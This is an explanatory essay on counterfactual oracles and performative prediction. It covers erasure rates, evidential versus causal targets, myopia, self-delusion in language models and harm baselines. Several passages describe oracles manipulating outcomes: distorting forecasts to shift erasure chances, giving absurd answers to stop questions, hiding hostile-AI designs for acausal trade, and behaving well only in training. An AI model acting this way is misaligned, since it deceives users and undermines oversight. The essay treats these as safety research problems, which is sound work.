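Asking several questions at once helps less than one might hope. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow a single erasure to cover many questions, with a reward equal to the sum of the scores. But suppose the oracle forecasts the profits of 100 companies on the same day. A recession would affect all of them, so the 100 scores provide a lot of information about differences between the companies but little about how often recessions happen.

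Varying the erasure rate can give a more accurate estimate from the same number of erasures. With rates of 1% and 10%, 1,000 forecasts yield 28 erasures, and the weighted average has a typical error of roughly 0.33 million. With 28 erasures at a constant rate, the error would be 0.38 million. The uneven rate does better because recession profits are furthest from the average, so extra observations of them reduce the error more.

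Hospitals face a similar trade-off with risk scores, which estimate a patient's chance of some illness. A high score leads doctors to treat the patient, which lowers the risk. If developers then refit the score to the latest patients, it will underestimate the risk for similar patients. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding the score from randomly chosen patients and refitting it only to their data. Its main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Patients in the holdout set would receive the best care available without the score.

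They warn against using a "natural" holdout set of patients who received a score but no treatment. Doctors had reasons for not treating those patients, much as there were reasons for the company's missed deadlines.

The best size for the holdout set balances two costs. If N patients include n in the holdout set, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the cost per patient without a score and k₂(n) is the cost per patient with a score fitted to n cases. To take an invented example, let k₁ be 1 and k₂(n) be 100/n. With 10,000 patients, the best holdout set has 1,000 people, or 10%. With a million patients, it has 10,000, or 1%. More patients benefit from each improvement in the score, so the best number to hold out rises, but more slowly than the population.

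If the true risks also drift over time, developers have to keep collecting new holdout sets. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total cost can then grow as slowly as N^(2/3). If developers never update the score, or refit it to patients whose doctors had already seen it, the cost grows at least in proportion to N. The result assumes that withholding a score has a finite cost. If it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, developers can't use a holdout set and have to accept a less accurate score for everybody.

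## What each target rewards the predictor for doing

The proof that a random switch makes honesty the best policy assumes that the answer can't affect the switch. If it can, the two readings of the target specify different numbers and also reward different behavior.

A predictor may treat its own answer as an intervention, which changes only later events, or as evidence about the world, including past events. This distinction is easy to confuse with the choice of target because both have a "causal" and an "evidential" version, but either kind of predictor can have either kind of target.

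### Trading accuracy for a better chance

In the 2017 design, the reward is I_E S(F, o), which is zero unless an erasure happens. The expected reward for an answer o is therefore

E[R | o] = P(E = 1 | o) × E[S | E = 1, o].

The second factor measures accuracy. If the first factor is the same for every answer, it only scales the rewards, and the most accurate answer gets the highest reward. If it varies with the answer, the oracle may get a higher reward by giving up some accuracy.

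Suppose the company's switch fires 1% of the time, whatever the economy is doing. The honest forecast is 6 million, with an average squared error of 4. A forecast of 7 million has an average squared error of 5. But the publisher likes good news and overrides half of the erasures when the forecast is 7 million or more, which lowers their chance to 0.5%. If the score is minus the squared error, the expected rewards are

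- 0.01 × (−4) = −0.04 for the honest forecast;
- 0.005 × (−5) = −0.025 for the distorted one.

The distorted forecast wins because the machine scores it half as often. Under do(E = 1), both forecasts are certain to go unread, so the honest forecast wins with −4 against the distorted forecast's −5.

Experts who advise on decisions can have a similar incentive. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) points out that ordinary proper scoring rules fail when a decision maker hears forecasts for several actions but can observe the result of only one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example in which one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%. The expert's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If the expert is honest, the decision maker takes the first action and the expert scores −0.69 on average. If the expert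 claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision maker takes the second and the expert scores −0.56 on average, because the result of the worse action is easier to predict.

Whether an oracle would learn to distort its forecasts depends on the training method. One method moves a network's forecast a little towards the observed profit after each erasure. Erasures are half as frequent when the network forecasts 7 million, but on average each one still pulls the forecast down towards 6 million, where it settles. A developer who instead compared two finished oracles by their total rewards would keep the one that forecasts 7 million.

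Hudson lists four ways a predictor could come to steer outcomes without anybody training it to. It might search possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might select among whole systems by their results. A system trained only on historical data might generalise badly once its predictions can affect events. Or future developers might use training methods that don't rely on gradients, the small corrections by which networks usually learn.

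### The sign of the score

Adding the same constant to every score normally changes nothing, but here it can reverse the incentive over erasure, because the reward stays at zero when people read the answer. Suppose the publisher is also embarrassed by bad news and hides forecasts of 5 million or less twice as often as usual. The last two columns give the expected reward without and with an added constant of 10:

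| Forecast | Chance of erasure | Squared error | Score: −error | Score: 10 − error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 5 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6 million | 1% | 4 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| 7 million | 0.5% | 5 | −0.025 | 0.025 |

When scores are negative, an erasure lowers the oracle's reward, so the oracle does best with the forecast that the publisher is least likely to hide. The gloomy forecast does best when scores are positive, because an erasure then raises the reward. The causal target doesn't reverse in this way. If 10 is added to scores of −5, −4 and −5, the honest forecast still scores highest.

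Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a more extreme version for an idealised agent that knows its environment and maximises total reward. Death ends the rewards, so it counts as zero reward. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids certain death whenever it has a better option, but if they are all negative, it seeks death.

A constant of 4 would remove the incentive in the company's case. The honest forecast would then have an expected reward of zero whatever the chance of erasure, and the other two forecasts would have negative expected rewards. But 4 works only while the oracle doesn't know whether there is a recession. Once it knows, its honest forecast has no error and an expected score of +4, so it can again gain by giving up some accuracy for a higher chance of erasure.

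Hudson proposes setting the constant through competition, so nobody needs to know it in advance. Each of two or more predictors receives its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose two oracles forecast the company's profit and the publisher hides or prints both forecasts together. If one honestly answers 6 million, the other receives zero for the same answer. Answering 7 million instead gives it 0.005 × (−5 + 4) = −0.005, where the 4 comes from the rival's error, even if the optimistic forecast halves the chance of erasure. In Hudson's small experiments, this kind of training could also remove manipulative behaviour that models had already learned. But his main proofs assume equally well-informed predictors. A better-informed oracle scores higher than its rival on average, so it gains when erasures become more likely.

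### Keeping the answer away from the switch

The simpler remedy is to decide at random, independently of the answer, whether to erase it, and to allow no overrides. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event unriggable if nothing the agent does can change its probability. They prove that giving the agent a fixed reward whenever an unriggable event happens makes it behave as if the event were impossible. For an oracle, the event is people reading the answer. The size and sign of the fixed reward then no longer matter, so it can be zero.

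Their main example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Half the attendees are adults. The robot earns about 0.50 points a person if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody. One of their remedies bases the drink reward on human age checks of a random 1% of people. The robot cannot affect who gets checked, much as an oracle should not be able to affect which answers go unread.

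An erasure can be unriggable without being independent of the background state. No forecast can cause the disasters that keep the port's staff from their screens, so the oracle has no incentive to distort its answer, but conditioning on the answer going unread still gives a share price of 55 rather than 99.5. In this theorem, acting as if people will never read the answer means discarding the worlds in which they do and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, which is the evidential reading. A random draw must be independent of the answer to remove the incentive, and also independent of the background state to make the two forecasts agree.

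If the publisher insists on treating some forecasts differently, the developers can use inverse-propensity weighting again, this time based on each answer's chance of erasure. An erased forecast of 6 million then counts 100 times and one of 7 million counts 200 times, which restores the comparison of −4 with −5. This works only if the developers know how the publisher reacts to every possible answer and every answer has some chance of erasure.

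The second condition may be hard to accept. Hudson notes that decision makers often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. Likewise, a publisher may refuse, for safety, to hide a warning of bankruptcy. The oracle would then always get a reward of zero for such a warning. If scores are negative, zero is the best possible reward, so the oracle would gain by raising false alarms. Zero is the worst reward if scores are positive, and the oracle would then gain by leaving out true warnings.

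Auditors could check for overrides by counting erasures, but to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between erasure rates of 1% and 0.5%, they would need roughly 4,700 forecasts of each kind, or about 26 years of daily forecasts. They could find overrides faster by fixing a secret list of random draws in advance and comparing it with what the publisher did, since a single override would show up as a mismatch. The list must also be kept secret from the oracle, so that the oracle can't predict the draw. Even a perfect audit of the draw wouldn't show whether the oracle's other answers, which people did read, affected the outcome.

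### An unread answer as evidence about one that people read

Suppose the newspaper asks its oracle about a bank run twice a day, and the oracle keeps no record of its answers. The newspaper prints the morning forecast, and depositors react to it as in the bank-run formula. The switch hides the evening forecast, and the machine scores it.

A predictor that treats its answer as an intervention takes the morning forecast as settled, even if it doesn't know what the forecast was. If it believes the paper printed 10%, the chance of a run is 10%, and its best evening answer is 10%.

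If a predictor treats its answer as evidence, its evening answer indicates what it probably answered that morning, because the same program had the same data then. Answering 10% in the evening suggests that the printed forecast was also 10%, which gives an expected penalty of 0.090, while answering 100% suggests a printed forecast of 100% and lowers the expected penalty to 0.054. The predictor therefore again has the incentive to steer that erasure was supposed to remove, even though nobody reads the answer that earns the reward.

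The link between the two forecasts has to be strong. Suppose the morning forecast matches the evening one with probability q and is otherwise 10%. Forecasting that a run is certain then has the lowest expected penalty only if q is above about 97%. The same program executed twice on identical data could easily meet that condition, but two different systems, or one system with fresh news, might not.

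Rubi and Johannes call the first kind of predictor causal and the second acausal. A causal oracle considers the effects of its prediction but ignores the logical connections between its own choice and the choices of copies, later versions and similar models. An acausal oracle considers these connections too.

To combine the two choices, let s(u, o) be the average score of answer o in background state u when nobody reads it, and let e(u, o) be the erasure propensity, which may depend on the answer as well as the state. The background state includes any earlier answers that people have read.

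| Target | Own answer treated as | Expected score | Incentive that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential: E = 1 happens | Intervention | Σ P(u) e(u, o) s(u, o) | Change the chance of erasure, if the answer can affect it |
| Evidential: E = 1 happens | Evidence | Σ P(u given o) e(u, o) s(u, o) | The same, and choose answers that suggest a predictable outcome or a favourable chance of erasure |
| Causal: do(E = 1) | Intervention | Σ P(u) s(u, o) | None within this one forecast |
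| Causal: do(E = 1) | Evidence | Σ P(u given o) s(u, o) | Choose answers that suggest earlier published ones made the outcome predictable |

Changing the target adds or removes the factor e(u, o), while changing the predictor replaces P(u) with P(u given o) or the reverse. Choosing the causal target therefore doesn't solve the newspaper's problem, because an intervention on the evening forecast leaves the morning one in print. Using an honest predictor also doesn't make the evidential target causal. If missed deadlines cause the erasures, the best answer in the first row is still 3.43 million.

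One remedy in the newspaper case is to show the oracle its morning forecast, so that its evening answer is no longer evidence about that forecast. But there may be other related answers that the oracle can't see, such as those of other oracles.

*Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes a worst case with two counterfactual oracles. Each hides in its answer the design of a hostile AI that would give the other oracle the maximum reward. When the first oracle's answer goes unread, people usually still read the second's, and if they build the AI it describes, the first oracle gets the maximum reward. An oracle doesn't benefit directly from its own message, so its only reason to send it is that doing so is evidence that the other oracle is doing the same. The post adds that whether oracles would do this depends on how they make decisions, their incentives and the precautions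 their users take.

A commenter on the post suggests that each oracle assume its own algorithm outputs nothing wherever it runs. For the newspaper, this would remove the morning forecast too. But it is hard to decide which other computations count as the same algorithm. The commenter compares the assumption to editing a simulated world so that the millionth digit of pi is always 7. The mathematics books in that world would contain the wrong digit, and anything that depended on it would also change. A forecast for a world in which every similar system outputs nothing might be a poor guide to ours.

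### Describing one world while living in another

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* concludes from its twin network that a counterfactual oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world, since nothing in that world affects its reward. This is right for the single question in the diagram. But if the oracle is also optimizing its reward for tomorrow's question, today's published answer can affect which question is asked.

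Rubi and Johannes therefore distinguish a counterfactual oracle from a "consequence-blind" one, which ignores every connection between its prediction and the world it is predicting. They compare a counterfactual oracle to someone whose friends ask whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still pick an answer that impresses the friends. Similarly, an oracle could describe a world where nobody reads its prediction, but choose the description for its effect on the people who will read it. Rubi and Johannes conclude that a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one only to the extent that it is consequence-blind.

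An oracle that considers each prediction in isolation is myopic. A non-myopic oracle may try to maximize its total score, in which case the sign of the scores matters again. With negative scores, every further question about the company lowers the total by 0.04 on average, so 1,000 more would lower it by 40. A forecast of 16 million has a squared error of 104 and an expected reward of −1.04. If that forecast looked so absurd that the company stopped asking, the oracle would lose one point but avoid losing 40. With positive scores, it would gain by encouraging people to ask as many easy questions as possible. Rubi and Johannes describe both policies and warn that they apply to counterfactual oracles too.

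Overlapping forecasts give a non-myopic oracle another incentive to steer. Suppose the switch hides a January forecast that the year's profit will be 6 million. By February, the oracle's data show a recession, and profit would be 2 million if nobody read the forecast. If the oracle publishes an honest 2 million, the reaction formula gives a profit of 2.6 million, and the January forecast receives a penalty of 11.56. If it publishes 7.67 million instead, the profit becomes 6 million, and the January penalty disappears. The false February forecast adds only about 0.32 to the expected penalty, because the switch has just a 1% chance of hiding it.

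Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by making the reward episodic. Each question is its own episode, and after an erasure, no new oracle starts until the outcome is known. This could mean long waits. With daily questions, a 1% erasure rate and outcomes that take three months, each run of about 100 questions would be followed by 90 days of waiting, so people would have an oracle only about half the time.

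Episodic scoring also doesn't guarantee a myopic oracle. If no prediction in the training data affects later questions, myopic and non-myopic oracles score identically, so their scores can't distinguish them. Replying to comments on Rubi and Johannes's post, one of the two says that myopia will more likely than not arise by default, but that no gradient pushes towards it and nobody can yet test for it reliably. The post does give one reason for optimism. To maximise its score, an oracle must first estimate the probabilities and then work out what to report. During training, the second step never improves on reporting the estimates directly, so training may favour that simpler policy.

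Developers could go further and forbid any training signal from the consequences of published answers, as Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

But myopia wouldn't protect the newspaper from an acausal oracle, because the false evening forecast improves its own score. Rubi and Johannes add that an acausal oracle might accept a worse score on one question if doing so were a sign that its past and future versions were making similar sacrifices for it. They hope that training will produce causal oracles by default, but a capable acausal oracle would give the same answers in training and differ only later, when it had something to gain.

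### An imagined world that is easy to predict

An oracle whose target involves no real erasures can't trade accuracy for a better chance of erasure. In the design from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, for example, erasures happen only in the planning world. The weakness of such a target, which Rubi and Johannes warn of, is that training may favour an unread world that is easy to predict.

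Suppose the company has published a forecast of 6 million every year. Its profit was 8.5 million in four years out of five and 5 million in the fifth. In fact, the unread profit would have been 7 million in normal years and 2 million in recessions. But the same record would also result if the unread profit were always 7 million, and readers usually reacted well, adding 1.5 million, but reacted badly one year in five, costing the company 2 million.

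If the unread profit varies, even the best forecast has an average squared error of 4. If the profit is always 7 million, a forecast of 7 million has no error. Training that adjusted the imagined world and the forecast together to improve the score would therefore move towards the world with constant profit. The oracle would look perfectly accurate, but its forecast would be 1 million higher than the true causal forecast. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle that treated the unread world as real would have no incentive to make it easier to predict, though such an oracle would be much harder to build.

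Developers can reduce the pressure by fitting the model of the world only to observations and freezing it before they train the forecaster, so that the score can't reward changes to the model. Both explanations still fit every published result, though, so this doesn't settle which is true.

The developers could test whether the unread profit is always 7 million by actually erasing a few answers. A single recession after an erasure, with a profit of 2 million, would rule that out, and 14 independent random erasures have a 96% chance of including at least one recession. Estimating the average unread profit to within 0.1 million would take 400 erasures. But the developers would again need a switch that the answers can't influence, and they could check only worlds that a switch can produce, which excludes a world without oracles.

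## Asking a trained predictor about the unread world

Most predictors learn from existing text or records rather than from randomly erased answers. To get a forecast for the unread world, a user has to specify in the query that nobody reads the forecast, and the answer depends on how the model interprets that condition.

### A condition in the query

Suppose a model is trained on the company's records, and somebody adds the sentence "Nobody read this forecast" to the query. In the records, 71% of unread forecasts fall in recessions. A model that treats the sentence as one more observation therefore raises the probability of a recession and predicts 3.43 million. The predictors that Hubinger and colleagues describe work this way.

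To answer 6 million, the model has to treat the sentence as an intervention, which leaves the probability of a recession at 20%.

The sentence may also be false. Operators could add it to every query and read the answers anyway, and a model that had learned this pattern would predict as many readers as usual. If readers reacted as in the experiment with 26 companies, and the model selected a forecast that would still be correct after publication, it would output 10.5 million. The same sentence can produce three very different forecasts, and someone who sees only the number can't tell which one they have.

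### Models that treat their own outputs as evidence

A similar confusion arises whenever a model generates text, because its own earlier words become part of its input. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the resulting errors self-delusions.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and the other with a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is, so it picks one at random. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it becomes certain that it has found the prize:

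P(prize | choice) = Σ P(prize | location, choice) P(location | choice) = 1.

The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which leaves the probabilities of the two locations at one half each:

P(prize | do(choice)) = Σ P(prize | location, choice) P(location) = 1/2.

The two formulas differ in the same way as the two forecasts of the company's profit. The prize's location corresponds to the background state, and the choice of box to the erasure.

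The error can grow over time. In a second example, a player repeatedly pulls one of five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model imitating the expert pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. A failure is three times as likely on a bad lever as on the best one, so it should count against lever 3. But if the model treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull favours lever 3 by six to one. Together, the pull and the failure favour lever 3 by two to one, and the probability that it is the best rises from 20% to 33%. If the model instead treats the pull as an intervention, that probability falls from 20% to about 8%. After ten failures in a row on lever 3, a model making this error would put the probability that lever 3 is the best above 99%.

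Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 pulls for each kind of model. In one run, the model that conditioned on its own pulls chose the same wrong lever 19 times and won five times. The model that treated its pulls as interventions ended all three runs mostly on the best lever, choosing it in 14 of the last 15 pulls. Three runs only illustrate the pattern, but the arithmetic explains it.

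For a language model, the "pulls" are the words it produces. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer corrects it twice, but it keeps returning to cheeseburgers because it treats its own earlier sentence as if someone who knew the menu had written it. The fix is to omit from Bayes's rule the probability that a knowledgeable writer would have produced the model's own words. The customer's words still count as evidence.

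An oracle can make the same mistake with its forecast. If it has just written "2 million" and treats this as an informed person's estimate, it will become more confident that there is a recession. The mistake matters less when the rest of the query already establishes the hidden fact. If the query states that there is a recession, the oracle's own words can't provide any more evidence of one.

### Training with an expert's corrections

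Ortega and colleagues propose training models differently on observations and on actions. For observations, they use factual teaching, which penalises the model according to the probability it gave to what happened. For actions, they use counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what an expert who knows the hidden facts would do, and draws its own action from that prediction. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and the penalty depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action.

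The approach works because the model learns from a history that includes its own actions, which it chose without knowing the hidden facts. In the box example, its choice matches the prize's location only half the time, so it learns that its choice is not evidence of the location.

The method needs an expert who can respond during training. Recordings of an expert aren't enough, because they can't show what happens after the model opens a different box from the one the expert opened. Another recording that begins with the model's choice may come from a case where the prize was somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem and noted that more recordings wouldn't solve it, because the hidden fact influenced the expert's choices in all of them.

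They also advise treating an observed word and the same word imposed from outside as two different symbols. Three yes-or-no symbols can form eight histories, or 64 if each symbol can be either observed or imposed. A model that has learned what usually accompanies unread forecasts may therefore have learned nothing about what happens when somebody hides a forecast.

### Experiments with language models

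No published experiment from 2026 appears to test directly whether language models distinguish "given that I gave this answer" from "if somebody made this my answer", but two experiments come close.

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested whether small language models can tell observing from intervening, though not for their own outputs. Xun trained models with about 26 million parameters on invented worlds. In the 50 test worlds, raising X also raises Y, but a hidden common cause makes high values of X go with low values of Y. The queries asked what Y would be if somebody set X to a given value. Each model also received four records as evidence, which came from observation, from interventions on X, or from both:

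| Evidence supplied | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Both kinds | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Even a perfect reader of the intervention records would get the direction wrong in about 9% of worlds, because the records are noisy, so the four errors in the last row are no more than expected. Noise does not explain the errors in the other rows, which the model made even though every training question was about interventions. When Xun deleted the observational records from the mixed queries, the same model's estimated effect of X went from slightly negative to 56% of its true size. The model could use the intervention records, but the observational records beside them kept it from doing so.

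This suggests that writing "if somebody hid the forecast" may not be enough when the same query lists past years with unread forecasts and low profits. The models were tiny, though. A version with 0.93 billion parameters still had a higher error rate with mixed evidence (31.8%) than with interventions alone (6%), but it is also far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

In the other experiment, Asvin G. and Lindsey (*From Simulation to Enaction*, 2026) gave language models their own answers and other models' answers to the same prompts. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its prediction over many possible next words. In models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, entropy was three to four times lower on their own text. A model without post-training showed no such gap. The post-trained models could also report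 when somebody else had written the beginning of their answer.

A model can discount its own words as evidence only if it can recognise them, and these models can. But Asvin G. and Lindsey did not measure what the models inferred about the world from each kind of text. A direct test could use the two boxes and ask for the probability that the prize is in the left one. After reading that the expert opened the left box, a model should assign 100%. After choosing the left box itself, or after somebody inserted that choice into its answer, it should assign 50%.

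### Conditions that contradict the data

The research organisation LawZero is developing the Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no goals of its own. In the 2025 plan, a world model proposes causal theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate P(Y | X), the probability of an answer Y given a question X. The assumption that the predictor's output has no influence then becomes part of X.

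The notation is evidential but the description is counterfactual, as in the 2017 oracle proposal. Under the causal theories, the machine could treat the assumption that nobody reads the forecast as an intervention, but P(Y | X) alone doesn't require it to.

The plan also notes that if the data rule out X, P(Y | X) is zero divided by zero, so every number is equally acceptable as an answer. Suppose the newspaper's archive contains last Tuesday's forecast and readers' letters about it, and someone asks for the probability of a bank run given that nobody read that forecast. The training objective would not penalise the model for answering 1% or 99%. The plan treats this freedom as dangerous because a hidden goal could determine which number the model gives.

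Its remedy is to reject queries whose conditions are contradictory or extremely improbable. This would also exclude some legitimate questions about unread answers. A cutoff of one in 10,000, for example, would exclude a question about a switch that fires once in a million trials but allow one about a switch that fires once in a hundred. Improbable conditions are also hard to learn about, because if a condition holds in only one training case out of a million, even a terrible answer for that case barely changes the average penalty.

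An intervention avoids the division by zero because the causal model still defines the outcome without readers. For last Tuesday, the newspaper would use the letters to infer what that day was like and then remove the readers from the model. This gives a definite number, but it depends on a causal model that the newspaper can't check against any unread forecast.

### Asking what each answer would cause

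One can ask about an answer's influence instead of supposing that it has none. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose asking the system, during training, how likely an event would be "if you were to output q", for many values of q. The system may in fact give some other answer. Under the bank-run formula, the correct replies would be 10% for q = 10%, 24.6% for q = 30% and 60% for q = 60%. Together, these replies describe how depositors react, and the system gets no reward for choosing one reaction over another.

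Fornasiere and colleagues call the accurate evaluation of such questions an open problem. One reason is that the newspaper prints only one number a day, so only one of the replies can be compared with what happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes between a conditional forecast being correct under conditions that can occur and being correct under conditions that never do. If the newspaper always prints 10%, its model could correctly predict what happens then and still be completely wrong about what printing 90% would cause. Printing 90% would show whether the model was wrong, but it might ruin the bank.

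The replies may also show that several answers are self-consistent. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing among them without regard to the consequences, for example by taking the least committal answer about the future. If that means the one closest to 50%, the newspaper would print 60%. The choice would serve no hidden goal, but a run on the bank would be six times as likely as if the newspaper printed 10%.

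Bengio and colleagues turn the question into a formal requirement. They distinguish the model's estimate from the prediction the system releases. The model must be able to answer queries that contain do(released prediction = q). Adding this term to a query may change the model's probabilities for future events but not for past ones, which include the training data and everything that could have caused them. Adding do(released prediction = 2 million) may therefore change its probabilities for what investors will do, but not its probability that a recession has already begun.

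To teach this, they suggest training the model on statements in do notation, which developers could generate from parts of causal models. Developers could also set up small situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome and add the results to the training data.

A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to release. It looks for a number q that the model would still give after taking its release into account:

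q = P(event | do(released prediction = q)).

In the bank-run example, 10%, 60% and 90% all satisfy this. The scaffold must choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit. One permitted rule is to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted harm, which here would be 10%.

If no number satisfies the equation, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. The regulator's deposit guarantee shows a weakness of this rule. Printing 30% leaves the chance of a run at 50%, a gap of 20 percentage points. Printing anything higher triggers the guarantee and cuts the chance to 5%, so the gap is at least 25 points. A scaffold that minimized only the gap would therefore print 30%, and the regulator would do nothing. Printing the unread forecast of 50% would be less accurate but would probably save the bank.

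### No prediction as a baseline

The system can also release nothing, which Bengio and colleagues represent with a special symbol, "noprediction". Intervening to set the release to this symbol gives a causal version of the unread answer. Nobody receives a forecast, and the probabilities the model assigns to past events stay the same.

The unread world is the baseline for their harm check. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it releases nothing. It then compares the log-odds of the two estimates, where the log-odds of a probability h are ln(h/(1 − h)). If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold, the system withholds it. On this scale, an increase from 2% to 4% counts as much as one from 40% to about 58%, so the check is sensitive to small increases in the probability of rare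 harms.

An evidential baseline could make the check fail, because a system of this kind tends to withhold answers when there is danger. Suppose conditions are dangerous 10% of the time. In the past, the system withheld 90% of its answers in dangerous conditions and 10% in calm ones. Without an answer, the chance of harm is 20% in dangerous conditions and 1% in calm ones. Releasing an answer doubles both. If the model can't tell which conditions hold now, its estimates are:

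| | Harm if released | Harm if withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential reading | 2.5% | 10.5% |
| Causal reading | 5.8% | 2.9% |

Half of the withheld answers came from dangerous conditions, so on the evidential reading, releasing the answer seems to make harm much less likely, and the system would release it. The causal reading correctly shows that the release doubles the risk. The log-odds of harm rise by about 0.72, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

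The baseline assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues note that cases where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis. A hospital waiting for a storm warning is one such case. A refusal can also change what users believe, even when it comes from an intervention that leaves the model's beliefs about the past fixed. Users who know that the system withholds dangerous answers may take the refusal as a warning.

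### The founder who reads the answer

Heitzig illustrates the objection that an unread forecast describes the wrong world with a founder who asks how likely their startup is to succeed. The investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money arrives and how hard everyone works. With no answer, the chance of success is 40%. If the oracle announces a single probability p, the chance becomes

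g(p) = p − (25/36) (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1).

| Announced chance | Resulting chance |
|---|---|
| No answer | 40% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |

The 40% forecast is correct as long as nobody reads it. Reading it discourages people, and the chance falls to about 31%. Announcing 31% lowers the chance to about 23%, and further corrections lead towards 10%. The self-consistent answers are 10%, 80% and 90%, but an oracle that picked one of them would largely determine the startup's future. The 80% answer is also unstable, because repeated corrections lead towards 10% from a slightly lower announcement and towards 90% from a slightly higher one.

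Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of values instead. A fixed rule builds this set, starting with 40%, the result of giving no answer, and then adding 31%, the result of announcing 40%. A reader who receives several values may act on any selection of them, so the rule adds the result of every possible selection and repeats this until no new values appear. The final set is the smallest one built this way that contains every outcome that acting on it could cause.

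Here the set covers everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%, because Heitzig also assumes that a wide range of values unsettles the founder and pulls the chance back towards 40%. If the answer must be an interval, it is 10% to 40%. Another version starts with all the self-consistent answers as well as the baseline and produces 10% to 90%, which gives the founder little to act on. Both rules remove the oracle's freedom to choose, but whoever picks the rule decides whether the founder hears that 90% is possible.

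To calculate the set, a model has to estimate what would follow from reports that the oracle never made. Heitzig remarks that conditioning and intervening give the same estimates if something outside the model supplies these hypothetical reports. They can differ if the model also represents how its own reports come about. Suppose half of all startups are strong, and an oracle with private data announces 90% for eight in ten strong startups and one in ten weak ones. Given that the oracle announced 90%, the probability that the startup is strong is about 89%. If a program inserts 90% to see what would follow, the probability stays at 50%, because the inserted number is not evidence about the startup.

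A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is still useful to a founder who reads it, just as a patient who intends to take a medicine may want to know what would happen without it. The founder needs the 40% to see that announcing 40% lowers the probability by nine percentage points, and that announcing 90% would raise it by 50. The self-consistent answers alone can't show this, because each one describes a world in which the announcement has already had its effect. Warnings such as the bank regulator's depend on the same kind of baseline.

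### Choosing the forecast for the question

The company's figures show how much the right forecast depends on what the person asking wants to know. They are based on the assumptions that forecasts go unread 1% of the time in normal conditions and 10% of the time in recessions, and that readers react as they did in the 26-company experiment.

| What the person wants to know | Suitable forecast | Figure |
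|---|---|---|
| What profit to expect when a forecast happens to go unread | Evidential | 3.43 million |
| What profit to expect if somebody withholds the next forecast | Causal | 6 million |
| What the profit would have been without readers, given that people did read the forecast | Causal, averaged over occasions with readers | 6.07 million |
| Which published forecast will still be correct after people react | Self-consistent | 10.5 million |
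| How much publishing a forecast of 6 million changes the profit | Difference between two interventions | +1.8 million |

An insurer who covers missed forecasts needs the first figure. A publisher deciding whether to print needs the second and the last. An investor who wants to know what the company will earn after publication needs the fourth.

"Assume nobody reads this" could be a request for any of the first three. Users can ask a trained model for the causal forecast more safely by describing why the forecast goes unread. "A random draw, unconnected with the economy, hid this forecast" should produce 6 million even from a model that treats every sentence as evidence, provided the model treats the description as true. It is more likely to do so if the operators really do make such draws and include the results in the training data.
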